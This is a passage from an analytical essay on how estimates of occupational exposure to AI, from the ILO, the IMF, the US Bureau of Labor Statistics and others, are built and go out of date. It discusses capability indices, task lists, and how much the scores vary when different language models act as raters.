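For the 2025 refinement, Gmyrek and colleagues brought in people. They worked first with Poland's national classification, which lists nearly 30,000 tasks and fits neatly inside the international one. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 each scored every task. All three gave clerical work the highest scores, but elsewhere they diverged, with Gemini placing most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6, and the researchers could not tell which model to trust. So they went through four further stages:

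1. They surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland, who used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate tasks from their own broad occupational group. After exclusions this gave 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks.
2. Labour-market specialists reviewed 608 of those tasks and changed the scores they thought wrong.
3. GPT-4o and Gemini compared the workers' and specialists' scores, proposed a final one, and extended the corrections to similar tasks that the specialists had not seen.
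4. GPT-4o then scored the international task list again, with corrected tasks as examples in its instructions.

The specialists made large changes. For example, they cut welding from the workers' average of 0.43 to 0.05, because a chatbot cannot do the physical work, and raised estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64. The ILO had chosen people who understood jobs rather than AI developers, reasoning that technologists tend to overestimate what their tools can do in a workplace.

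The workers had more direct experience of the jobs than OpenAI's contractors, but often not much. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own work. Half of the respondents never used generative AI. Frequent users gave higher scores, as did people who knew the task. If the ILO repeated the survey after more Poles had started using AI, the scores might rise even if the technology had not changed.

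The final scores, averaged by occupation, had a correlation of 0.92 between the international list and the Polish list. The same system produced both sets of scores from the same corrected examples, so the correlation shows that the system scores consistently when the wording changes, but not that the scores are right.

The table compares the two releases.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average occupation score | 0.30 | 0.29 |
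| Share of world employment in the highest group | 2.3% ("automation") | 3.3% ("Gradient 4") |
| Share in the other groups | 29.2% (13.0% "augmentation", 16.2% "the big unknown") | 20.5% ("Gradients 1–3") |
| Total | 31.5% | 23.8% |

AI improved a great deal between the two releases, yet the average hardly moved and the total share fell by nearly eight percentage points. At the same time the share in the highest group went up. This looks contradictory, but the rule for sorting occupations makes it possible. If $\mu$ is the average score of an occupation's tasks and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, the occupation belongs to Gradient 4 when

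$$\mu \geq 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu - \sigma \geq 0.5$$

Suppose an imaginary clerk's task scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average minus the standard deviation is 0.45, which is too low for Gradient 4, the highest group. If a new round of scoring lowers the average to 0.65 and the standard deviation to 0.10, the result is 0.55, and the clerk enters Gradient 4 with a lower average than before. Scores within occupations did become much less spread out in 2025, so some of the rise from 2.3% to 3.3% may have come from narrower scoring rather than any change in what AI can do.

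The occupations whose scores changed most give better evidence than the totals. Clerical jobs remained the most exposed, but their average scores fell. In 2023, GPT-4 had assigned scores of up to 0.9 to tasks such as taking notes at meetings and scheduling appointments. After two years of experience with the tools, Gmyrek and colleagues considered this too optimistic, because such tasks still took substantial human effort. This part of the revision corrects an error in the first index, since AI had not become worse at taking notes.

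Scores rose for web and media developers, database and statistical specialists, and some financial and software occupations. The researchers attribute this to new capabilities. By 2025, models could work with images, audio and video, and had begun to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Capability drift is a plausible explanation, but the raters and the method had also changed. Nobody gave the 2023 system the 2025 test, which would have separated the effect of new capabilities from the effect of those changes.

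One step may have kept the new scores close to the old ones. The researchers picked out 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than 25% and chose by hand between the old and new values, debating 64 of them as a group. This review would catch scores that had changed without good reason but miss any that should have changed and had not.

### The IMF's complementarity adjustment

Pizzinelli and colleagues adjusted Felten, Raj and Seamans's index to account for complementarity, the potential for AI to support people in an occupation instead of replacing them. Two occupations can depend equally on abilities that AI shares, yet face different risks. A judge and a court clerk both read, reason and write all day, but the public may insist that a person decide the case, while few people mind how the record is typed. The adjusted index keeps the same assumptions about AI but gives an occupation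 a lower score if its complementarity is high. The researchers applied both versions to labour data from six countries.

*Gen-AI*, published by Cazzaniga and colleagues in January 2024, estimated that about 40% of employment worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, was exposed to AI. It introduced a new method for dividing the exposed jobs by whether AI was more likely to help or displace the people in them, but its exposure scores came from an index that predates ChatGPT. The 40% figure therefore reflects AI as it was several years before 2024.

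The ILO's 2025 global estimate was 24%, compared with the IMF's 40% sixteen months earlier. The IMF's staff started from abilities and the ILO's from tasks, and they used different thresholds for "exposed". The lower figure therefore does not mean that exposure to AI fell between the two publications.

Complementarity can also go out of date, because it depends partly on customs and rules, such as whether patients accept a diagnosis without a doctor. In discussing barriers to adoption, Gmyrek and colleagues note that few viewers may want an avatar to read the evening news and that banks may hesitate to let AI approve mortgages. Such opinions could last for decades or change in a year or two, and a better AI system would not by itself determine which.

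### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics's categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects American employment ten years ahead. Its staff first used Felten, Raj and Seamans's 2021 scores to find occupations that generative AI might affect, and later updated those scores with Eloundou and colleagues'. In August 2026 the Bureau published its own exposure categories.

These combine five outside sources. Three compare what AI can do with the tasks or abilities in a job. The other two record how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, matched to O\*NET. The Bureau converts each source into percentile ranks, which keep an occupation's position in the list but discard its score. It then uses clustering, a statistical technique that groups similar cases, to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed, a trade publication, counted 206 occupations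 in the highest group.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that the three theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, which it describes as "already in the past". Most of the five sources leave out image and video generation. The usage records are newer, but they may overrepresent early adopters of particular products. The new classification that government statisticians issued in August 2026 was therefore based largely on AI systems more than three years old.

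Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics evidently knew about later systems. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a factsheet with the same date, they write that their research for the projections also considered image and video generation and agentic AI. That knowledge could influence the employment forecasts without appearing in the exposure categories.

Newer sources would not fully solve the problem, because ranks do not show changes that affect all occupations equally. The Bureau warns that its categories are relative and do not imply high or low exposure in absolute terms. They show that web developers are more exposed than most workers, but not how much web developers' exposure has risen since 2023.

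The categories are also not employment forecasts. Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the highest group, yet the Bureau expects employment to grow by nearly 4% for web developers and fall by 5% for customer service representatives by 2035.

This is almost entirely a new method compared with the Bureau's previous scores. Better AI affects the scores only through the usage records, to the extent that people had adopted it.

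### How far do the indices agree?

The Bureau's decision to combine sources follows advice from researchers who found single scores unreliable. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared a decade of such scores and found weak and sometimes negative correlations, though they had expected the scores mostly to agree. On average, one score accounted for only 11% of the variation in another. For example, Webb's measure of exposure to software was negatively correlated with an earlier measure of how much people use computers at work.

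The comparison exaggerates the disagreement because it includes measures of routine manual work, exposure to robots and the share of workers with a degree, and there is little reason to expect a robot score to match a language-model score. The averages may also leave out Eloundou and colleagues' scores, the most widely used index. They match, to three decimal places, the averages in an earlier preprint by Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), which did not yet include those scores.

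The researchers also tested the scores against records from unemployment insurance offices in every American state from 2010 to 2020. They calculated "unemployment risk", the share of the workforce receiving unemployment benefits, for each broad occupational group, state and month. No score predicted it well on its own. In the preprint, Arntz and colleagues' score did best, explaining 10.7% of the variation, while Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. Both scores use the same expert labels, so most of that difference must again come from method.

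The scores did much better together. When Frank and colleagues added them to a model that already included education, skills, season and region, the scores explained a further 18% of the variation in unemployment risk. According to Lund and colleagues, the combined scores explain 29.8% by themselves and the full model explains 75.5%. Frank and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different aspects of AI exposure, and that relying on only one misrepresents AI's effect on work.

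They are right to warn against relying on a single score, since the choice of index can decide whether low-paid or high-paid workers appear most exposed. It is less certain that the combined scores measure exposure to AI. The unemployment records end in 2020, more than two years before the language models that Eloundou and colleagues' raters had in mind, so if those scores helped predict unemployment in the 2010s, they must have reflected some other feature of the jobs. The records also distinguish only broad occupational groups, of which the American classification has about two dozen. With so many scores and so few groups, a statistical model may partly be using the scores to tell the groups apart. Construction workers, for example, claim benefits more often in winter for reasons that have little to do with AI.

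Combining exposure scores doesn't make them current. A blend of indices from 2013, 2018 and 2023 isn't based on any single level of AI capability, so users can't tell which AI system it describes.

Rai suggests what some of the scores may have in common. Across 773 occupations, he compared Felten, Raj and Seamans's 2021 index, Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings, and Webb's patent scores with simple indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each occupation requires.

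| Correlation with | Felten, Raj and Seamans | Eloundou and colleagues (GPT-4) | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-ability index | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Manual-ability index | −0.91 | −0.83 | not reported |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | – | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Although the estimates often disagree, Felten, Raj and Seamans's index and the GPT-4 ratings agree closely, possibly because both mostly measure how much of a job is mental work. In Rai's analysis, higher exposure on either measure is associated with higher wages, but the association turns negative once he controls for cognitive content. Differences that economists find between "AI-exposed" occupations and others may therefore only reflect differences between office and manual jobs.

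Some overlap is appropriate because language models do cognitive work, so an accurate measure of exposure to them should be higher for mathematicians than for roofers. A correlation of 0.70 also leaves about half of the variation in the GPT-4 ratings unexplained by the cognitive index, and some of that variation could be real information about AI. Webb's scores are unrelated to cognitive ability, but that does not show that they are better. Rai did not test whether they measure AI exposure, and random numbers would also be unrelated to cognitive ability.

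If Rai is right, an estimate's apparent stability is poor evidence that it is still current. The amount of thinking a job requires changes slowly, so a score that mainly reflects it will rank occupations in nearly the same order every year. Felten, Raj and Seamans's ranking barely changed when they narrowed it to language models, but that would probably have happened whatever those models could do.

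## Which parts of an estimate go out of date, and how fast?

An estimate's ranking of occupations can stay the same while AI changes, so it is better to check each part of the estimate separately. Five parts can go out of date: the capability baseline, the wording of the rubric, the task list, the time weights, and the employment counts that researchers use to turn occupation scores into national figures. A new AI model can surpass the baseline within months, while an occupation's task list may go unrevised for years. Employment counts are easy to replace, and replacing them can make an old estimate look newer than it is.

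### The capability baseline

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score for each model. Epoch AI says models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so no single test could cover the whole period since 2023. The table shows the highest-scoring model at several dates.

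| Date | Model | ECI | Points above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | 0 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 129 | 3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 10 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 24 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 36 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 48 |

The 2023 baseline went out of date slowly at first. Fourteen months after GPT-4 came out, the best model scored less than three points above it, a gap within the margin of error for GPT-4's score (121 to 130). An economist who used the 2023 exposure scores in early 2024 had little reason to worry that they were based on outdated AI capabilities.

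Progress then sped up. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature had gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, so the acceleration is better established than its date.

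In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174, five points above the previous high. The trend pointed to about 168 for that week, with a likely range of 164 to 174. They caution that this is only one data point. Still, an estimate that assumed the best model of June 2026 fell about 12 points behind in five months, slightly more than a GPT-4 estimate did in its first eighteen months. Replacing exposure scores every two years would have been more often than necessary in 2024 but not often enough in 2026.

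The gap also depends on the starting point. Humlum and Vestergaard treat the direct-exposure labels as a measure of GPT-3.5. A June 2023 version of that model scores 113, which makes the gap to the November record 61 points instead of 48.

### Why the gap is not 26%

Lund and colleagues used the index to estimate how far the 2023 scores had fallen behind. They reported that the leading models of 2026 scored 26.0% above GPT-4's 126, which implies a score of about 159, roughly what the best models scored in spring 2026. The same calculation gives a gap of 38% for November.

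The difference of 33 points is meaningful, but the percentage is not. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary. For convenience, its researchers set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and they warn that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. The formula behind the index shows why this rules out percentages. If $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, the model's expected result on that benchmark is

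$$\text{result} = \sigma\big(k_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $k_b$ is how steeply results on the benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a result between 0 and 1. Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. If Epoch's researchers subtracted 100 from every model and every benchmark, all the expected results would stay the same. GPT-4 would then score 26 and the spring 2026 models 59, a gap of 127%. In the same way, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

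Epoch AI treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so gaps in points can be compared. The gap between GPT-4 and the November record is 48 points, which is 2.4 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 solved 92% of a set of school-level word problems, which left later models almost no room to improve. It solved only 1% of a set modelled on a mathematics competition for strong pupils. GPT-5 at a high setting solved 91% of the competition problems and 27% of a much harder set called FrontierMath. Exposure labels for work tasks probably behave similarly, because a better model cannot raise the label of a task that already counts as fully exposed.

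Lund and colleagues add that greater capability does not necessarily mean greater economic impact. Nor does it translate directly into exposure. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not change linearly with the index, and that developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that top the index.

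### How drift moves the scores

If the size of capability drift were known, its effect on an estimate could be calculated. In a hypothetical example, 13.5% of tasks are E1, 41.4% are E2 or E3, and the remaining 45.1% are E0, which is close to the average in GPT-4's 2023 ratings. Alpha gives no credit for E2 and E3 tasks, which need added software, so it is 0.135. Beta gives them half credit and is 0.342, while zeta gives them full credit and is 0.549.

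Now suppose that better models make a fifth of the E2 and E3 tasks possible with a chatbot alone. That moves 8.3% of all tasks into E1:

$$\alpha = 0.135 + 0.083 = 0.218$$
$$\beta = 0.218 + 0.5 \times 0.331 = 0.383$$
$$\zeta = 0.218 + 0.331 = 0.549$$

The fifth is an assumption chosen for illustration, not a measured rate. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

| Assumed change | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
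|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| A fifth of E2 and E3 tasks become E1 | 0.218 | 0.383 | 0.549 |
| Half of them become E1 | 0.342 | 0.446 | 0.549 |
| All of them become E1 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| A fifth become E1, and a tenth of E0 tasks become E2 | 0.218 | 0.406 | 0.594 |

In the second row, the same change in AI raises alpha by 61% and beta by 12% but leaves zeta unchanged. Researchers who used different scores could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the 2023 estimate was still good. A stable zeta would not be evidence that AI had not improved, since only progress on E0 tasks can raise it.

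In the third row, alpha equals the original beta, 0.342, so the half credit in beta can be read as a forecast of how much work a chatbot will be able to speed up by itself once half of the E2 and E3 tasks no longer need special software. That may already have happened in some occupations.

Drift also changes the order of occupations. Two occupations can both have a beta of 0.40 even if one has 40% E1 tasks and the rest E0, while the other has 80% E2 tasks and the rest E0. If a fifth of E2 tasks become E1, the first occupation stays at 0.40 and the second rises to 0.48. If all of them do, the second reaches 0.80. A data file that lists only beta doesn't show this difference. If it also lists alpha and zeta, a researcher can subtract alpha from zeta to see how much of an occupation's work depends on software that the raters had to imagine. The result is 0 for the first occupation and 0.80 for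 the second, so the second's beta is far more likely to be out of date.

### Why counts jump when averages barely move

The invented country's clerks crossed a cut-off when one of their tasks changed. Many occupations can cross one at once while the average barely moves. For example, ten occupations of equal size might each have twenty equally weighted tasks. If five have a beta of 0.475 and five have 0.20, the average is about 0.34. Moving one task from E2 to E1 in each of the higher-scoring five adds 0.025 to each of their scores. The average rises only to 0.35, but the share of occupations at or above 0.5 rises from zero to half.

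The average can also rise without any more occupations reaching the cut-off. If the other five occupations had risen from 0.20 to 0.45, for example, the average would have gone up by 0.125. The size of a jump depends on how many workers are in occupations just below the cut-off, which a headline figure doesn't show.

Of the 2023 study's two best-known results, the one people quote most often has less room to rise as AI improves. The share of workers in occupations with a beta of at least 0.1 was already 80%, so it can rise by at most 20 percentage points. The share in occupations at or above 0.5 was 19%, so it could rise by up to 81 points.

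### The wording of the rubric

A rubric goes out of date in steps, because each assumption in it holds until a product comes out that breaks it. Ordinary products exceeded the 2023 limits on images, length and recent facts at different times, so the instructions went from describing current AI accurately to being partly accurate, then mostly wrong.

The rating instructions describe the model as OpenAI's most powerful, a description that fits a different system every few months, but they also set a fixed limit of about 2,000 words of context. Anyone applying them in 2026 would have to choose between picturing the newest model and obeying limits that no longer apply to it. Two careful raters could choose differently, and their scores would then differ for reasons unrelated to the task.

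The 50% rule also depends on the period, because a model has to save time compared with the worker's usual tools, and those tools change. Once search engines and word processors include AI functions, a rater who counts them as ordinary software may decide that a separate chatbot saves much less than half the time. The rater would then give the task a lower exposure label, even though AI had become more useful for it.

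Rewriting the rubric solves these problems, but the new scores cannot be compared with the old ones because they measure something different. Scores under the old wording remain comparable but, though accurate, describe an obsolete system.

### The task list

O\*NET's task lists change more slowly. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates since 2023 in which O\*NET's staff re-rated, dropped or added tasks. The staff revise only some occupations in each update and carry the rest over, so two occupations in the same release can have task lists of very different ages. Each task statement has a date, which a researcher can check before trusting a score.

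The number of tasks on the list fell by about 2% between the version that Eloundou and colleagues used and the August 2026 release. Turnover must be larger, since additions partly offset deletions. Even so, the list has changed far less than the AI that researchers compare it with.

A recent task list can still be incomplete. For TaskNet, a Stanford project described in a November 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Jennifer Wang and colleagues interviewed 132 workers in six occupations about their daily work. According to *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026), an automated interview system collected 2,726 task descriptions, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements. Another 318 workers in the same occupations rated the statements' relevance and importance. Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart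 in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing O\*NET statement.

The researchers then checked both lists against reports from workers whose interviews they had not used. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks in those reports and O\*NET covered 79%, so despite the 79 missing statements, O\*NET had evidently captured most of what these workers do.

The missing fifth can still change an exposure score substantially. Suppose an occupation scores 0.40 on the tasks that O\*NET lists, and these make up 79% of the job. The true score is about 0.32 (0.79 × 0.40) if none of the unlisted work is exposed, and about 0.53 if all of it is. When Wang and colleagues estimated exposure with their own lists, some results were higher and others lower, so adding a fixed amount to the old scores would not correct them.

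TaskNet is evidence that O\*NET's task lists have gaps, but not that they have gone out of date, because workers may have been doing some of the 79 unlisted tasks for decades. Somebody would have to repeat the interviews after a few years to separate old omissions from new work.

AI may make the lists go out of date faster by changing who does what. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) studies more than 800,000 work-related messages from American ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups. Chin and Richmond used ChatGPT to match each message to one of O\*NET's work activities, then compared that activity with the sender's stated occupation.

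| Type of message | Share of work messages |
|---|---|
| Generic, such as writing e-mails or scheduling | 61.5% |
| Typical of the sender's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Typical of another occupation | 16.8% |

Excluding generic messages, 43.5% of messages concerned another occupation's tasks. The share was 77% among customer-experience staff and 75% among designers. Marketing and engineering tasks spread most widely. For example, a salesperson might explore customer data that once went to an analyst, or a marketer might fix a website fault without waiting for a developer.

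Chin and Richmond, who work at OpenAI, conclude that measures based only on existing job descriptions will gradually diverge from how people actually work. That is plausible, but their figures don't show how far the two have diverged. The figures are counts of messages rather than hours, and people may ask a chatbot for help especially when a task is unfamiliar. The study also covers a single period, so it can't show whether designers did less of this work before they had AI. Some of the crossover may reflect the same gaps that Wang and colleagues found. Chin and Richmond leave open whether these habits will lead to lasting changes in people's responsibilities.

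If the habits last, a score based on an old task list will tend to be too low for the salesperson. The list leaves out tasks that salespeople have taken on because AI makes them easy, and such tasks are, almost by definition, exposed. The effect on the score of the analyst who used to do this work is harder to predict, because it depends on what the analyst does instead.

### Time weights and employment counts

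Where an estimate weights tasks by time, the weights usually come from O\*NET's surveys of workers and are no newer than the last survey of that occupation. AI can make them wrong by doing exactly what the exposure score predicts. If a share $X$ of a job consists of exposed tasks, and AI halves the time they take, their new share of the shorter working week is

$$X' = \frac{X/2}{X/2 + (1 - X)} = \frac{X}{2 - X}$$

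The purchasing clerk from the opening example scored 0.70 once an AI agent could collect prices by itself. If the clerk then uses the agent for every exposed task, and it halves the time for each, the same formula gives 0.54 because exposed tasks now take up a smaller share of the clerk's working time. The clerk might instead spend the spare hours comparing more suppliers, which would keep the exposed share high. A new survey could show which had happened, but a researcher who applies old weights to a new AI system has to assume that the clerk's time is divided among tasks as it was before.

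Employment counts are the easiest part to keep current because statistical agencies regularly publish new ones. Over a few years, changes in these counts usually affect an estimate less than changes in the labels. In the invented country with 100,000 clerks and 300,000 builders, average exposure was 0.15. If a tenth of the clerks lost their jobs and left the workforce, it would fall to 0.14, whereas giving full credit for one of the clerk's tasks raised it to 0.21. The fall would be easy to misread because it would come from exposed workers losing their jobs.

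New employment counts can make an estimate seem more current than it is. Multiplying 2026 employment by 2023 exposure scores gives the number of people who work in 2026 in occupations that raters considered exposed to the AI of early 2023, but a study published in 2026 may present the result as the number of workers exposed in 2026.

### Physical work

Estimates for language models leave out most physical work, where the technology has changed more slowly. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) introduces an exposure index for robots, defined as autonomous machines that sense and act. It estimates that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, or 34% of all working hours. It also finds that each year robots have become able to do only about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them.

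That 2% is a share of the work robots cannot yet do, which is about 26% of all physical work. At this rate, robots would gain roughly half a percentage point of all physical work in a year, and after ten years the share they cannot do would shrink from 26% to about 21%. If the pace held, a robot-exposure estimate could stay roughly accurate for a decade, much longer than any recent estimate for language models. But the rate is based on past progress, and it would be too low if better AI models also made robots more capable.

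The estimate of how much physical work robots can do is less certain than its slow change suggests, because it depends on where the robot has to work. 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, that the researchers distinguished three settings: places designed for robots, such as assembly lines; orderly sites, such as warehouses; and unpredictable ones, such as roads. Most of the 74% of physical work that robots could do is possible only in limited settings. A stricter rule about which settings count would lower the estimate immediately, even if the robots did not change.

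The cost part of an estimate changes at its own rate. Anthropic finds that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A robot can weld, for instance, but automating both the welding and the work around it, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, about 3% a year according to 최, the share of tasks for which robots are cheaper will take 40 years to reach 10%.

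Judgments about physical work can change a lot over a longer period, as driving shows. In 2003 Autor and colleagues used driving through city traffic as an example of work that computers could not yet do, and in 2026 Anthropic ranked driving among the jobs most exposed to robots. The 2023 scores cannot reflect that change, because Eloundou and colleagues asked only about language models and software built on them. A low 2023 score for a driver means that these tools would help little with driving, whether or not self-driving cars could do the work.

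## What happens when newer models rate the same tasks again?

The obvious way to update the 2023 scores is to have a newer language model rate the same tasks. This is cheap, and several groups of researchers have tried it. But the new scores can differ from the old ones because AI has improved (capability drift), because the new model rates more harshly or generously (rater drift), or because the researchers rewrote the rubric. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the two scores alone.

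The purchasing clerk from the opening example scored 0.45 in 2023 and 0.70 in 2026. Suppose a researcher asks the 2026 rater to apply the 2023 rubric, with its text-only chatbot, and gets 0.55. The job, the rules and the imagined AI are the same as in 2023, so 0.10 of the increase comes from the rater. The other 0.15 comes from the new rubric, including its description of a better AI system. If $S(q, r)$ is the score that rater $r$ gives under rubric $q$, then

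$$S(q_{26}, r_{26}) - S(q_{23}, r_{23}) = \underbrace{S(q_{23}, r_{26}) - S(q_{23}, r_{23})}_{\text{change of rater}} + \underbrace{S(q_{26}, r_{26}) - S(q_{23}, r_{26})}_{\text{change of rubric and AI}}$$

To separate the effect of better AI from the effect of the other new rules, the researcher would have to change only the description of the AI.

Rating the same tasks again with a newer model works only if the model bases its ratings on the AI that the rubric describes. A 2026 model may have been trained on too much information about later systems to judge a chatbot of early 2023 fairly, and some rubrics don't describe a particular system. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) uses a 2026 model to rate whether a "frontier" language model with ordinary tools could do each task to a professional standard. The tasks come from a 2021 release of O\*NET, but the paper acknowledges that the ratings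 reflect the frontier of 2026. Repeating the exercise with a later model will change both the rater and the capability baseline at once.

The studies changed different parts of the rating process. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) kept the 2023 rubric and changed the rater. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) gave one new rubric to nine models. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) kept the rater and changed the AI that the rater was asked to imagine. Two 2026 papers by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi changed both the rubric and the raters.

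| | Original GPT-4 as rater | Newer models as raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 rubric | Eloundou and colleagues | Yin and colleagues; one check by Henseke and colleagues |
| Newer rubric | None of these studies | Henseke and colleagues; Dominski and Lee; Mouchel and colleagues; *Who Counts as Exposed?* |

The empty cell would contain the original rater's ratings of a modern AI system. It would be hard to fill because Eloundou and colleagues used an early version of a proprietary model.

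### New raters under the 2023 rubric

Yin and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the 2023 rubric to identical tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports from their paper that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, a 3.6-fold difference, and that agreement on labels ranged from 57% to 73%. In 2023, GPT-4 and the human raters had chosen the same label about 66% of the time, so the new models agreed with one another roughly as well as GPT-4 had agreed with people.

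All three models came out in 2025 and rated the same descriptions under the same rules, so better AI can't explain the gap between their ratings. An economist who had re-rated the tasks with only one of them couldn't have seen how much the result depended on the choice of model.

Two articles describe the range "14% to 51%" in incompatible ways. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, from Yin's own university, Northwestern, describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin for IZA World of Labor, describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The paper's abstract supports Northwestern's version, because it reports the 3.6-fold gap for average exposure, and 51 divided by 14 is about 3.6. Northwestern gives a much wider range, 3% to 51%, for the share of occupations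 at high risk. The two ranges may have been confused because both end at 51%.

One would expect a cut-off to produce the wider range for occupations. But the order of occupations also changed between raters, according to Northwestern University, and Yin says the rankings "barely correlate". Comparing ranks instead of scores therefore won't remove the disagreement, as it would if some raters only gave higher scores overall. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 placed them much lower, and the raters also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives.

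These differences carried over into employment research. Yin and colleagues ran the same analysis on each model's scores, comparing changes over time among workers with high and low exposure. The largest estimated effect on individuals was 2.4 times the smallest. When they analysed counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, and another's gave a positive effect too weak to distinguish from zero. IZA World of Labor's article describes this as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains, which slightly overstates the second result.

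Yin and colleagues argue that the errors in exposure scores aren't random, because they depend on which model does the rating and which occupation it rates. For example, a model might consistently overrate managers' exposure. If employers happened to hire more managers after 2022 for unrelated reasons, the growth would look like an effect of AI exposure. Random errors usually make an estimated effect look smaller than it is, but errors like these can make it too large, too small or the wrong sign, and a bigger sample of workers doesn't remove them.

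### Why other researchers found better agreement

Henseke and colleagues took 44 work activities from a British survey and asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai to rate each one in 25 occupational groups. The rubric used the familiar labels but with a lower time-saving threshold of 25%. Each model gave a probability for every label instead of choosing one. The researchers then weighted the results by how important workers said each activity was to their job.

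The share of British jobs rated highly exposed (above 0.5) ranged from less than 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, and average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. Rankings of which work was more exposed varied much less, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92.

The researchers also measured how much each part of the rating process affected the ratings. In the table, 1 means that repeated ratings ranked the work in exactly the same order. The random seed is the number that starts a model's random choices, so changing it amounts to asking the same question again.

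| What differed between the ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Switching from one Google model to another changed the order about as much as switching to another company's model. A researcher who updates an index with the same company's latest model to keep the series consistent may therefore introduce as much rater drift as one who switches companies.

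The number of tasks in each request can also change a model's ratings. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a study of which tasks people could hand over to AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated 100 tasks twice under identical conditions, and the two sets agreed almost perfectly, at 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance. When the same model received 25 tasks per request instead of one, agreement with the one-at-a-time ratings was only 0.60. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.80 beforehand, so they decided against batching. Someone who batched 19,000 ratings to save money could easily have changed the scores without noticing.

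Other studies report closer agreement between models than Yin and colleagues did. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which analyses 750 million Chinese job advertisements, used fourteen models and found that a single model's ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for exposure and 0.92 for manual skill. Reliability was lowest, at 0.57, for human complementarity, the quality that the IMF's staff tried to adjust for. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which rates how well AI could learn tasks by trial and reward, reports correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 between its main rater's occupation scores and those of two other models. The three models' average scores were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100.

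The 2023 rubric may be part of the reason. Henseke and colleagues had one model apply both the 2023 rubric and their own, which isolates the effect of the rubric. Agreement between the model's two sets of ratings was 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models under the new rubric, so changing the rubric altered the order of the ratings more than changing the model did.

The original 2023 rubric also gave an average of 0.54, higher than any of the nine models gave under the new one, even though the original is stricter about time savings. When the researchers raised the new rubric's time-savings threshold from 25% to 50% and changed nothing else, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, and the ranking hardly changed. Something else in the original rubric must raise scores, possibly the requirement to choose a single label. If a model thinks a task is 60% likely to be E1 and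 40% likely to be E0, choosing the likelier label gives a score of 1, while weighting by the probabilities gives 0.6. Forced choices would also make models disagree more on borderline tasks, since a small difference in judgment can turn a 0 into a 1.

So language models are not always as inconsistent as Yin and colleagues found. Their result still matters most for anyone who wants to extend the 2023 series, because that requires the 2023 rubric, which modern raters seem to apply unreliably.

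### One rater, five stages of AI

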